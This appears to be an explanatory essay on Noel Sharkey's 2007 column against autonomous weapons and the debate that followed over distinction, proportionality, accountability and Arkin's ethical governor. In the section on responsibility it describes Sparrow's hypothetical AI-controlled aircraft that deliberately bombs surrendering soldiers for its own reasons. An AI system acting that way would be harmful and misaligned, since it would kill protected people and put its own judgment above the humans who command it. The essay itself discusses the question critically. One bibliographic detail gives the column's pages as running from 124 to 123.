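# Noel Sharkey's "Automated Killers and the Computing Profession" (2007)

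## What the 2007 article said

*Automated Killers and the Computing Profession* (2007) is a short column that Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wrote for *Computer*, a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. Sharkey warned fellow computer scientists that armed forces were turning their research into weapons, and that the US military wanted robots that could make their own decisions about killing. Lawyers and diplomats now call such machines autonomous weapons, and the press calls them killer robots. Governments have argued over them at the United Nations for more than a decade.

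The column appeared in November 2007, in volume 40, number 11 of the magazine (DOI 10.1109/MC.2007.372). It starts on page 124 and finishes on page 123. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011), Sharkey cited it as "Automated killers and computer professionals" and gave the pages as 106 to 108.

Sharkey held two chairs at Sheffield, one in artificial intelligence and robotics and the other in public engagement. He was known for his research on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and as the head judge on *Robot Wars*, a BBC contest between home-built fighting robots. This publicity led to his interest in military robots. In the interview *Moral and Legal Aspects of Military Robots* (2010), he recalled that journalists had begun asking him about them, so he read every US plan for unmanned systems he could get. The plans shocked him, especially the push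 towards autonomous systems that apply lethal force. In Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he said he had become aware of the threat in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans.

Sharkey published the results three times. *Robot wars are a reality*, a comment piece in The Guardian, came out in August 2007. *Automated Killers and the Computing Profession* followed in November, and in winter 2008 he covered the same ground in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British organisation that campaigns on the ethics of science. The pieces share most of their facts and some whole sentences, so it makes sense to read them together.

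Sharkey was not the first computing professional to raise the matter. In January 2007, Philip Argy, president of the Australian Computer Society, had written in a national newspaper about Korean guard robots that could fire on people autonomously, as the blog post *Ethics of Killer Robots* (2007) noted. Philosophers were also writing about it. Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007) discussed the US Army's plan for something like a robot army by 2012.

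### Degrees of autonomy and two rules of war

Weapons differ in how much control a person has over them. A person steers and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance. A semi-autonomous weapon does part of the work, typically moving itself, while a person still decides whether to shoot. Sharkey's example in the winter 2008 article was the Predator drone. In 2002 a Predator navigated itself to a position above a car full of al-Qaida suspects, and pilots 7,000 miles away decided to destroy the car with Hellfire missiles. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

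People who work on the subject classify the machines differently. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, the philosopher Robert Sparrow described the Predator as remotely controlled, because a person picks its targets, and reserved "autonomous" for systems in which an onboard computer picks them. That disagreement is harmless, since a human decides to kill under either description. Machines that can operate with or without human control are harder to classify. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report funded by the US Navy, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) described a South Korean sentry robot made by Samsung that could question a suspect, identify a likely intruder and fire its weapon by itself. An army could switch such a robot between human control and independent operation without changing the hardware. In the 2010 interview, Sharkey asked whether a cruise missile counts as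 an unmanned system, and he expected definitions to cause trouble for any arms control treaty.

Specialists say there is a human "in the loop" when a person makes each decision to use lethal force. Every armed robot that the US had in the field in 2007 worked this way, and Sharkey had no special complaint about it. He wrote in the winter 2008 article that using such machines "carries only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike". By 2011 he was warning about a weaker arrangement, the human "on the loop", who sends the machines in, watches them and can perhaps call them off if the radio link holds. A commentator for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, responded to Sharkey's warnings by pointing out that even with a human in the loop, a person with too much information and too little time may formally approve what the machine proposes without making a moral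 decision.

Everything Sharkey wrote on the subject draws on two rules from the laws of war, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. The protection extends to wounded soldiers, the sick and captives, so a machine would need to do more than recognise an enemy uniform. Proportionality applies when a commander has a legitimate target but civilians are nearby. It requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

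Sharkey illustrated the second rule with a drone strike on a village where US forces hoped to kill an al-Qaeda leader. Senior officers reportedly knew that children would probably die and judged the target valuable enough. Children died, and DNA tests later showed that the leader had not been there. The legal question is whether the officers properly weighed the deaths they expected against the value of the target, regardless of how the strike turned out, and there is no obvious unit for comparing the two.

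### The column's evidence

Sharkey opened by asking his colleagues when they would realise that their projects in artificial intelligence and autonomous robotics "have been harnessed to manufacture killing machines". He included himself in the question by writing "we" and "our". He called the situation "grim reality", not Terminator-style science fiction.

Sharkey wrote that South Korea and Israel had deployed armed robot border guards, and that China, India, Russia, Singapore and the UK were increasingly using military robots. The United States was the most heavily involved. Robots were integral to Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation project estimated to cost more than $230 billion, and Congress had set a goal of making one-third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. More than 4,000 robots were in use in Iraq, and others in Afghanistan. Over five years, the US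 military would spend another $1.7 billion on ground robots, several of them "armed and dangerous".

The $230 billion was the price of the whole modernisation project, including crewed vehicles and a communications network, and only part of it was for robots. The 4,000 figure was for all robots in Iraq, where the models in wide use were mostly small tracked robots for finding and destroying roadside bombs. The news story that Sharkey cited for the number in his winter 2008 article was about a bomb-detector contract. Armed ground robots had only just arrived. Sharkey wrote in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that the first three were deployed in June 2007. They were SWORDS, tracked robots that can carry a machine gun. Lin and colleagues explained that SWORDS could navigate to a location by satellite, but that a soldier a safe distance away fired its weapon.

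The figures showed that military robots were spreading and that Washington wanted more of them. They did not show a US robot choosing whom to kill, and Sharkey did not claim they did. For that part of his warning, he relied on the armed forces' stated aims, writing that fully autonomous robots that make their own decisions about lethality appeared high on the US military agenda.

Sharkey also wrote that the military wanted autonomy because it would let a single soldier on the battlefield start a large-scale robot attack from the air or on the ground. Remote control does not allow this, because each machine occupies at least one trained operator and needs a working radio link, so an army with a hundred operators can fight with roughly a hundred machines. In the winter 2008 article, Sharkey added that the robots were cheap to make and needed fewer personnel, and that the US Navy expected them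 to perform better in complex missions. He quoted the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, which in 2005 had recommended "aggressively exploiting the considerable warfighting benefits offered by autonomous vehicles".

His reading of the agenda holds up fairly well. The US published a roadmap for unmanned systems only a month after the column, and Discover's *Killer military robots gaining independence* reported that robots with power over life and death featured prominently in it. A 2009 US Air Force plan, which Sharkey quoted in his 2011 article, was blunter. Its planners expected advances in AI to let systems make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input, though within legal and policy constraints. Sharkey doubted that machines could stay within those constraints.

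### What became of the American plans

Sharkey called the US plans "massive and realistic". They were certainly massive, but turned out not to be realistic, at least on land.

Congress set the one-third goal for ground vehicles in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, which it passed in 2000, so writers give slightly different dates for it. The same act, as quoted in *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), also set a goal that one-third of the aircraft for deep strikes into enemy territory be unmanned by 2010. In a 2002 report for the National Academies, experts were already unsure whether the technology for unmanned ground vehicles could develop fast enough to keep up with Future Combat Systems, whose first units the Army hoped to field as early as 2010.

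The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009 but continued some parts of it separately. Funding for the ground robots ran down soon afterwards. The US Army's budget document *FCS Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2012) shows it dropping from $200 million in fiscal 2011 to $36 million in fiscal 2012 and then ending, with about $13 million moving to another programme. As late as July 2012, the military's ground robotics office still described itself in RS JPO's *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012) as ready to take the lead in meeting the one-third goal. Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, then conceded that the Army would fall well short. She said in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* that the target had been "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and too technically difficult.

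The Army kept trying, and in 2019 it began work on a Robotic Combat Vehicle in light, medium and heavy versions. In May 2025 it replaced that plan because of complexity and rising costs. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* describes the new plan, which is based on commercial vehicles with a price cap of $650,000 each.

This counts less against Sharkey than it might seem. Congress had asked for vehicles without crews, and a driverless tank with a remote gunner would have met the target without being an autonomous weapon. His warning also did not depend on the machines working well. He told Times Higher Education in 2009 that the danger lay in people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, and he thought the military's picture of AI came from science fiction. An army with that picture might well announce a target it could not reach, but it might also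 field a weapon that did not work properly, which was what worried him. Lin and colleagues shared the concern about timing, writing that official deadlines put pressure on developers to rush, which raises the risk of poor design.

The history weakens the sense of urgency. In August 2007 Sharkey wrote in The Guardian that "we are sleepwalking into a brave new world" of robots that decide whom to kill, and he feared that a robot arms race might soon be hard to stop. But the US took much longer than Congress had planned just to remove the drivers from ground vehicles, which was a preliminary step.

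### The objections, and what Sharkey wanted from his colleagues

Sharkey's central objection was that the machines were not clever enough for the job. In his best-known version of it, from the Guardian piece, he wrote that we were about to hand decisions on human fatality to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". The winter 2008 article responds to a US Navy document that had suggested a simple way around the ethical problem, which was to let men target men and machines target machines. Under this scheme, devised by the naval engineer John Canning, a robot would aim at the weapon and not the person. Sharkey replied that a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without also pinpointing whoever was holding it, and could not reliably tell a weapon from anything else. In the example people tend to remember, a child in a city at war might point her ice cream at a robot to share it, and the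 robot might shoot her.

The example works because no attentive soldier would make the robot's mistake. A person sees the child, the ice cream and the friendly gesture all at once, while the robot in the story detects only an object pointed at it. The index terms for the *Computer* column include both "Canning" and "Ice", so Sharkey very probably used the exchange there too.

In the winter 2008 article, Sharkey also doubted that an "artificial conscience", the US Army's idea of software that would make ethical decisions about lethal force, could cope with the near-infinite variety of situations in a place full of civilians. He feared that public relations officers would use its promise to quiet opposition. He argued that autonomous robots would be outside the chain of command, could not discriminate reliably, and had no way to measure disproportionate suffering. It would also be difficult,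 perhaps impossible, to say who was responsible for a fatal mishap. In October 2007, a month before the column came out, a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army had already malfunctioned and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. Lin and colleagues included the accident in their report.

Sharkey addressed his opening question to the computing profession because he thought its members knew better than policymakers how limited their own systems were. At a minimum, he wanted them to recognise where the work was going. He had called in The Guardian for international legislation and a code of ethics for autonomous robots at war, and in late February 2008 he made his case at a conference at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. He urged governments there to assess the risks at once, and estimated that an amateur could build an autonomous robot weapon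 for as little as £250, according to Times Higher Education's *Expert warns of robot arms race* (2008). He came to believe that senior academics in particular owe it to the public to speak up, though he admitted in a footnote to the 2010 interview that doing so was "not a well rewarded career move".

Sharkey did not object to all robots, even in the military. He was happy with robots that clean floors, harvest crops or disarm bombs, and said in 2010 that he would rather see some of the money for armed drones go into detecting explosives at a distance. Scientific American reported that he wanted the world to prohibit autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules of war. Such a ban would lapse if engineers built a machine that could comply, so his case for it depends on his reasons for thinking they were nowhere near doing so.

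## Why Sharkey held that machines cannot lawfully choose whom to kill

Sharkey set out those reasons in a series of papers between 2008 and 2012. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008), published in the journal Science, has a few paragraphs on weapons, which cover only discrimination. The article also deals with robots that look after children and the elderly. The fullest version of the case is *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), which he wrote for FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of a German association of computer scientists who campaign for peace. He wrote *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) for lawyers, in the International Review of the Red Cross. In these two longer papers, he also argued that a machine cannot judge proportionality and that nobody could properly answer for what it did.

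### Telling civilians from fighters

A robot perceives the world through cameras, infrared and temperature sensors, sonar and lasers. In 2009 Sharkey thought these might establish that something was a human being, but not much else. Laboratory programs could recognise faces and expressions, but not on people moving about in real time, and British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up. His 2012 example was the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly ones, and dives on the radar if it finds no match. The Harpy can discriminate in this limited way, but it cannot tell an air-defence radar from one on top of a school.

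Even with perfect sensors, a computer programmed with the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" would need a definition of a civilian that it could apply. Sharkey could not find one in the laws of war. As he read it, the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense. Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian only as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter, such as regular forces and organised militias. To apply that definition, the machine must already be able to recognise the fighters.

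This step is weaker than it looks, because a programmer does not have to define every category. Neural networks, Sharkey's own research subject, can learn to recognise a cat from labelled examples. But someone has to label the examples, and a photograph does not show whether a man belongs to a militia. A person's legal status often depends on things no camera can see, which is a bigger problem than the lack of a legal definition.

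Sharkey's third point was that telling insurgents from civilians takes an understanding of what people intend and what they are likely to do next. He conceded that robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombardment if all combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, but he thought the whole point of robot weapons was to fight insurgents, who dress like everyone else. He gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Even a perfect detector would report armed people in the first case and enemy fighters in the second, and it would be wrong to shoot in either. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, added that men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, and that a computer may be unable to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush.

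Defenders of the weapons reply that the law requires less than this. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that the law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, for example by dropping his weapon and raising his hands, so his enemies do not have to infer this intention. In irregular war, soldiers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, but civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A machine could therefore hold its fire until someone aimed or fired a weapon, and detecting that is largely a matter of recognising objects.

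This is a good answer to the example of the rifles, because a child would be safe from such a machine until he pointed the rifle at somebody, and a frightened soldier might well shoot him then too. It works less well for other cases. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who plant bombs may be taking a direct part in hostilities without appearing to, and suggests that a cautious program would spare them. Such a machine might be lawful, but it would miss many of the insurgents that armies wanted robots to fight. Signs of surrender can also be unclear. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's commentator noted in *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!* that a flag of truce may be a T-shirt or a muddy handkerchief. The enemy will learn to dress like the people that cautious robots spare, but using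 less cautious robots will lead to war crimes.

### The BLU-108 and its boundary

Sharkey's most useful example was an existing weapon, the BLU-108, made by Textron Defense Systems. It is a submunition, a small weapon that a larger bomb releases. It parachutes towards the ground until an altitude sensor fires a rocket, which spins it back upwards. It then throws out four warheads at right angles to one another. Each warhead uses an infrared sensor to find hot objects, such as vehicles with their engines running, and a laser to measure their profile, and it attacks when it finds a match.

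Nobody chooses which particular vehicle the BLU-108 attacks, so it arguably already fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. Sharkey thought that engineers of the 1940s or 1950s would certainly have called it a robot. It can tell hot from cold and tall from short, but not an army lorry from a bus, so over a town it would destroy buses and cars. He wrote that only the accurate judgement of the people who decide where to drop it keeps it lawful. They can make that judgement because the warheads reach no further than 820 feet in any direction, so they only need to know that the area contains nothing but enemy armour.

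Only fuel or battery power limits how far a mobile robot can travel, and it may lose radio contact on the way. Sparrow had described a missile then under development, the US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, that was to search 33 square miles for its targets, more than 400 times the area of a circle with a radius of 820 feet. Sharkey also found a 2008 Air Force call for submunitions that could pursue a moving target and "reacquire" it after losing it. If the target were a truck and it overtook a school bus, he wrote, the weapon might lock on to the bus instead. It could then kill the children on the bus even if the person who launched it had been right to target the truck.

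The best-known legal reply, Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), partly agrees with this argument. Schmitt was answering a Human Rights Watch report that wanted the weapons banned. He argued that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants at all can be lawful, because some battlefields contain no civilians. An army could use it against tanks in a remote desert, or a navy could use it far from shipping routes. But he added that such a weapon must have limits on its range or operating time that stop it from straying to where civilians are, and that a system meant for hunting people in cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from combatants.

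Schmitt inferred from this that the law needs to control how armies use the weapons, and that a general ban would be a mistake. Sharkey had accepted in 2009 that lawyers could treat robots confined to a "kill box" like a bombing mission. So the two men disagreed less about the law than about whether armies would keep the robots confined. Schmitt has the stronger case on the narrow legal point, and Sparrow came to agree that the weapons are not inherently indiscriminate, since machines can tell submarines, aircraft and tanks from civilian traffic fairly reliably. Sharkey's argument is strongest against free-ranging robots among civilians, the kind he named in the opening line of the 2012 paper.

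### Proportionality without a unit

The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and Sharkey objected that such wording "is not a specification". A program would need numbers for the harm and the advantage, and a way to convert one into the other, but the laws of war contain none of these. He asked what value anyone could put on killing an insurgent relative to the life of a child.

Military advantage is especially hard to estimate. Sharkey thought the calculation should compare how the war would go with and without the attack, but nobody can observe both. The planner must also discount the target's value by the chance that the target is not there. In 2002, the CIA operators of a Predator drone took a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile that killed three people. According to later reports, they were local men looking for scrap metal. Informants may also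 lie. In Operation Phoenix, an American assassination programme in Vietnam, South Vietnamese officials put people on its list to cancel gambling debts or settle family quarrels.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested that robots might calculate proportionality better than people do. Sharkey replied in 2012 by splitting the problem in two. The "easy" problem is to limit the harm once someone has decided to attack, by choosing the right munition and aiming it well. US forces already had software for this, called bugsplat. In Sharkey's illustration, using it for a strike near a school with 200 children might mean that fifty of them died instead of all 200. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to strike at all, and he thought software was no help with that.

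Sharkey admitted that people have no metric either. He wrote that commanders make such decisions almost daily, using a measure that is ultimately subjective. The lack of a metric therefore cannot be what disqualifies the machine. He thought commanders had experience, awareness of the situation and accountability instead.

Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage for themselves, and proposed that human operators decide in advance how much civilian harm was acceptable for each kind of target. A person would therefore still make the moral judgement. The limit for a tank, for example, would be very low. The machine would estimate the likely harm and hold its fire if the estimate exceeded the limit. Software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it depending on whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it.

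How much earlier the acceptable number of civilian deaths is set matters a great deal. Schmitt's own example was an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians. The attack yields more advantage at the start of a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so a number that was right at launch may be wrong days later. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argued that the only legal question is whether the commander deployed the weapon lawfully given what was known at the time. That standard is fair for a weapon that strikes within minutes in a place the commander knows, but a commander's knowledge at launch covers much less of what a robot does after roaming for three days. The BLU-108 raises the same problem because of distance rather than time.

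### Who answers for the machine

A court can imprison a soldier for an unlawful killing, but Sharkey wrote that there is no way to punish a robot. Being switched off would matter no more to it than a threat to break off the door for leaving stains would matter to his washing machine. He feared it would also be hard to say who was to blame, because the manufacturer, designer, programmer, defence ministry, generals and operator were all candidates. In 2012 he added that someone might claim the device had been damaged or tampered with.

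Sparrow's argument, published earlier in the same year as the column, is more radical. He held that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that an army that cannot meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin. He then imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asked whom a court should try for the killings.

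The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a machine that learns from experience will do things they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered its deployment, but if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander did not control that choice. To punish the machine, we would have to be able to make it suffer in a way that moved us. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as bad as sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it.

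Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them, but not enough to bear responsibility. This creates a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and there is nobody we can fairly hold to account. Sparrow accepted that an army could hold the commander responsible, but thought this would be unfair.

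Sharkey cited Sparrow in support in his 2012 chapter *Killing Made Easy*, but their arguments are about different kinds of machine. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises because the machine is intelligent enough to have its own reasons for acting. Sharkey's machines were "not bright enough to be called stupid", and Sparrow said that such weapons remain comparable to long-range artillery, for which the commander is plainly responsible. Sharkey therefore cannot rely on Sparrow's conclusion. He is left with a practical worry about blame being spread among many people, which also arises when a guided missile goes astray.

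The reply that the commander is responsible for the weapon meets that worry rather well. Schmitt argued that someone who launches an autonomous weapon into a situation where it will probably cause excessive civilian harm has broken the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the weapon only carries out a process and that any breach must lie in the human choice to use it. In its example, an enemy headquarters has five to ten civilians inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone, while an armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The commander knows this in advance and is responsible for the choice, and the article concludes that the law would require the commander to use the drone.

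The reply is less convincing when the error is unforeseeable. A weapon might pass every test and then bomb the surrendering soldiers. If the commander had good reason to trust it, the deaths look like an accident, and Sparrow allowed that accidents happen in any war. If the commander knew that nobody could predict what it would do, launching it was reckless. But recklessness is a lesser charge than massacre, and nobody would be responsible for the massacre itself.

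Lawyers cannot easily close this gap with the doctrine of superior responsibility, under which commanders answer for the crimes of their subordinates. Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* explains that the doctrine assumes a relationship between people, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a subordinate. The doctrine also requires the commander to be guilty of something he did himself.

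Sharkey thought it unfair to blame whoever had the last contact with the robot when the fault might lie with the programmer or with the policymakers who decided to deploy it. He also rejected a suggestion by the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman that trials are just one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that insisting on them might block machines that would save civilians. He replied that more civilians could be in danger without accountability. He gave no evidence for this, though it is a reasonable fear.

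### From discussion to prohibition

Sharkey's demands grew stronger between 2008 and 2012. In the winter 2008 article, he called for "international discussion and legislation" about how, where and when armies could use autonomous robots, which assumed that they would use them somewhere. In *Science* that December, he asked for discussion and policy guidelines. In 2009 he wanted governments to severely restrict or ban deployment until they had discussed how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test". He did not say what the test would contain, but a weapon could in principle pass it. He called his next major paper *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), although in its abstract he asked only that leaders deal with the legal and moral issues before the technology spread. By 2012 he was calling for "a total global ban on the development of autonomous lethal targeting".

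The 2012 demand drops the test and covers development as well as deployment. Sharkey had come to suspect that human-level discrimination, with the common sense it requires, "may be computationally intractable", meaning that no practical amount of computing would achieve it. He offered no proof, and conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. But he did not think anyone should rely on such a breakthrough when civilian lives were at stake.

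Sharkey wanted to ban development because arming a robot is easy once the rest of it works. The Predator began as a surveillance aircraft, and the US fitted it with missiles in 2001. An unarmed robot that locates people is not legally a weapon, so the rules on new weapons might not apply until it was too late. He also expected a country about to lose a war to use whatever weapons it had. In 1996 the International Court of Justice had declined to say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, and Sharkey thought governments would reason the same way about robots.

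Sharkey took as his model the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which coalitions of campaign groups had pushed through. The US, Russia and China had not signed them, yet he saw little substantial use of either weapon afterwards. The precedent looks weaker now that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war.

### What better technology would change

The objection about sensors was always the most likely to weaken as technology improved. Sharkey expected machines to manage some discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that they can already recognise uniforms and gestures of surrender. His point about common sense has weakened too. In 2011 he could call AI systems "notoriously bad" at reasoning about the real world, but that description no longer fits the best ones. The computer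 on a small drone may still be unable to do such reasoning in the middle of a battle, but that would be an engineering problem rather than an objection in principle.

Proportionality is different, because no sensor can measure how many lives destroying a bridge is worth. If machines came to make such judgements as well as good commanders do, Sharkey would have to argue that a person should make them anyway. His worry that blame would be spread among many people does not depend much on technology, and governments could reduce the problem by naming a responsible officer before each launch. Sparrow's responsibility gap would widen as technology improved, because nobody else controls the choices of the more capable machines.

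Sharkey also made arguments that do not depend on machines making mistakes. In 2011 he wrote that it is not always appropriate to kill an enemy combatant, even if the machine has identified them correctly. In *Killing Made Easy*, he added that a robot with every rule of war and a human ability to discriminate would still not be ethical in the way a person is, because rules need interpretation. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"* (2018), he wrote that delegating the decision to kill to a machine "crosses a fundamental moral line". *Programmed to Obey* (2025) similarly suggests that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war to the letter and still conflict with the humanitarian spirit behind them.

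Sparrow has tried to explain where such a line would come from. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argued that even in war we owe our enemies a relationship between persons, in which someone considers whether this particular human being is a legitimate target, and that nobody does this when a machine selects the target. This argument works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, as the reply about commanders assumes, then the commander kills with it, and whether that is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses. Sparrow thought such conventions matter enough to justify a ban, but he conceded that the foundations are weaker than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed.

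## The case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Sharkey's two main opponents among engineers agreed with him that robots at the time could not tell civilians from fighters. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed avoiding the problem by having robots target weapons instead of people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expected engineers to solve it eventually, and thought robots would then obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

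### Canning's bow and archer

Canning's proposal came out of talks with the Navy's lawyers. In a chapter for Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he explained that they were going to require a human in the loop for any unmanned weapon designed to attack people, but might let a weapon fire by itself if it was designed to target the "bow" or the "arrow" and not the human "archer". Canning found that the US already had several such weapons. The Aegis defence system on Navy ships and the Army's Patriot missiles both have automatic modes, and Captor mines attack submarines but not surface ships. He saw the same pattern in landmine law, where treaties outlaw anti-personnel mines, which cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, but anti-tank mines remain legal because they attack things.

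Canning thought a robot might not need to destroy a tank, because it could disable the engine or put a hole through the main gun. If some of the crew died anyway, they were lawful targets. Disarming an infantryman is harder because he carries his weapon. Canning's "dream machine" would march up to an enemy soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half, give him back the pieces and tell him to have a nice day. More practically, Canning suggested that non-lethal weapons might separate soldiers from their rifles.

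Sharkey replied that a robot cannot separate the weapon from the person holding it. He added in *Killing Made Easy* that an enemy could put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital to trick the robot into attacking it. Canning's argument is stronger for missiles, submarines and tanks on open ground, because these are not held by a person, but Sharkey is right about rifles. A bullet aimed at a rifle will often hit the man holding it, so the robot has to know whether it may shoot him, which is the problem Canning wanted to avoid.

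### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin did not think robots had to be perfect, because soldiers are not. He relied on a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office, and Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) quoted its summary in *Robots in War*. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines believed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10 per cent reported mistreating an Iraqi non-combatant unnecessarily. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite ethical training.

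These troubling numbers show that soldiers fall well short of the law. But none of them is a rate of unlawful shootings, which a robot would have to improve on, so it remains open whether a machine would come closer to obeying the law.

In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin gave several reasons why robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if that gets it destroyed. Engineers can build it without fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and can give it better sensors than human eyes. It would not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and soldiers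 who knew this might behave better.

The point about self-protection is the best of these. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching car contains a bomb may die, so he has a strong reason to shoot early. But a person operating a robot remotely is not in danger either, so an army could get most of this benefit from remote control. Arkin answered that the pace of battle is leaving remote operators too little time to make an informed decision. That is sometimes true, for instance when a missile is approaching a ship, but it is hard to see why it should be true when the potential target is a man standing in a street.

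Sharkey agreed that robots do not get angry, but replied that they do not feel sympathy or remorse either. He would have preferred to spend the money on better ethical training and closer monitoring of troops. One of Arkin's cases complicates this reply, because a pilot's apparent sympathy did not save a wounded man. CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, a reprint of a 2008 New Scientist report, describes an Apache helicopter attack in Iraq that killed two of three men laying roadside bombs and wounded the third. A superior ordered the pilot to kill the wounded man, and the pilot reluctantly did so. Arkin hoped that an autonomous system would recognise the man as effectively a prisoner of war, refuse the order and explain why.

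### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's best-known proposal, developed with US Army funding, was the ethical governor, a software component that blocks a robot's lethal action if it breaks encoded rules of war. According to Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), he first described all the behaviours with which an autonomous robot could produce a lethal response. He then constrained them with prohibitions and obligations derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot.

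In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) formally defined the governor's job. When the robot's control system proposes a lethal response, the governor tests whether it belongs to the set of responses that the constraints permit. If so, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the robot does not fire. The governor then notifies the planning software, which can look for other tactics or change the mission, and tells the operator which constraints the attack might have broken.

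Sharkey took an example from The Economist in which a Predator is about to destroy a car full of terrorists when the car starts to overtake a school bus. The control system proposes firing a missile, but a constraint prohibits it because of the children, so the governor blocks the shot. The planning software waits until the car is clear of the bus. The control system then proposes the missile again, and no constraint prohibits it.

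Sharkey asked how the robot would know that the bus was full of children and not guards. The governor takes that information as given. If the recognition software labels the passengers as guards, the children will die even if every later step works as Arkin designed it. In the 2010 interview, Sharkey said that apart from research there was "absolutely no point" in having a system of ethical rules without the right input. He and Arkin bet a pint of beer on whether technology for discrimination would be in operation within twenty-five years, by about 2035. Arkin thought it would, and Sharkey thought he was being overly optimistic.

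Sharkey also thought the governor applied its rules too rigidly. He mentioned troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets out of respect. A programmer who thinks of funerals can add a rule for them, but Sharkey feared that the list of exceptions might be infinite. Software that learns from examples does not need such a list, so this objection is weaker than it was. But the attraction of the governor was that lawyers could read its rules, and they cannot read a neural network in the same way.

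The governor did not solve proportionality either. A constraint can forbid any attack likely to kill more than a certain number of civilians, but a person has to choose the number, as in Schmitt's proposal. In the conclusion of his technical report, which Schneier quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary" and listed converting international law into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" remaining. He also expected battlefield robots to be more like dogs than soldiers, useful in specialised situations.

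Canning had his own doubts about the governor. He thought that the chance of delivering such complex software without bugs at the first attempt was close to zero, and that nobody would know when they had removed the last bug. He also thought a machine that targeted people by itself was unlikely to pass a legal review.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) described a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission, and discussed what might follow if operators could override the governor. The advisor helps with Sharkey's worry that blame would be spread among many people, because an army can establish in advance who authorised what. It does not close Sparrow's responsibility gap, since the person who gave the authorisation still may not control an intelligent machine's decisions.

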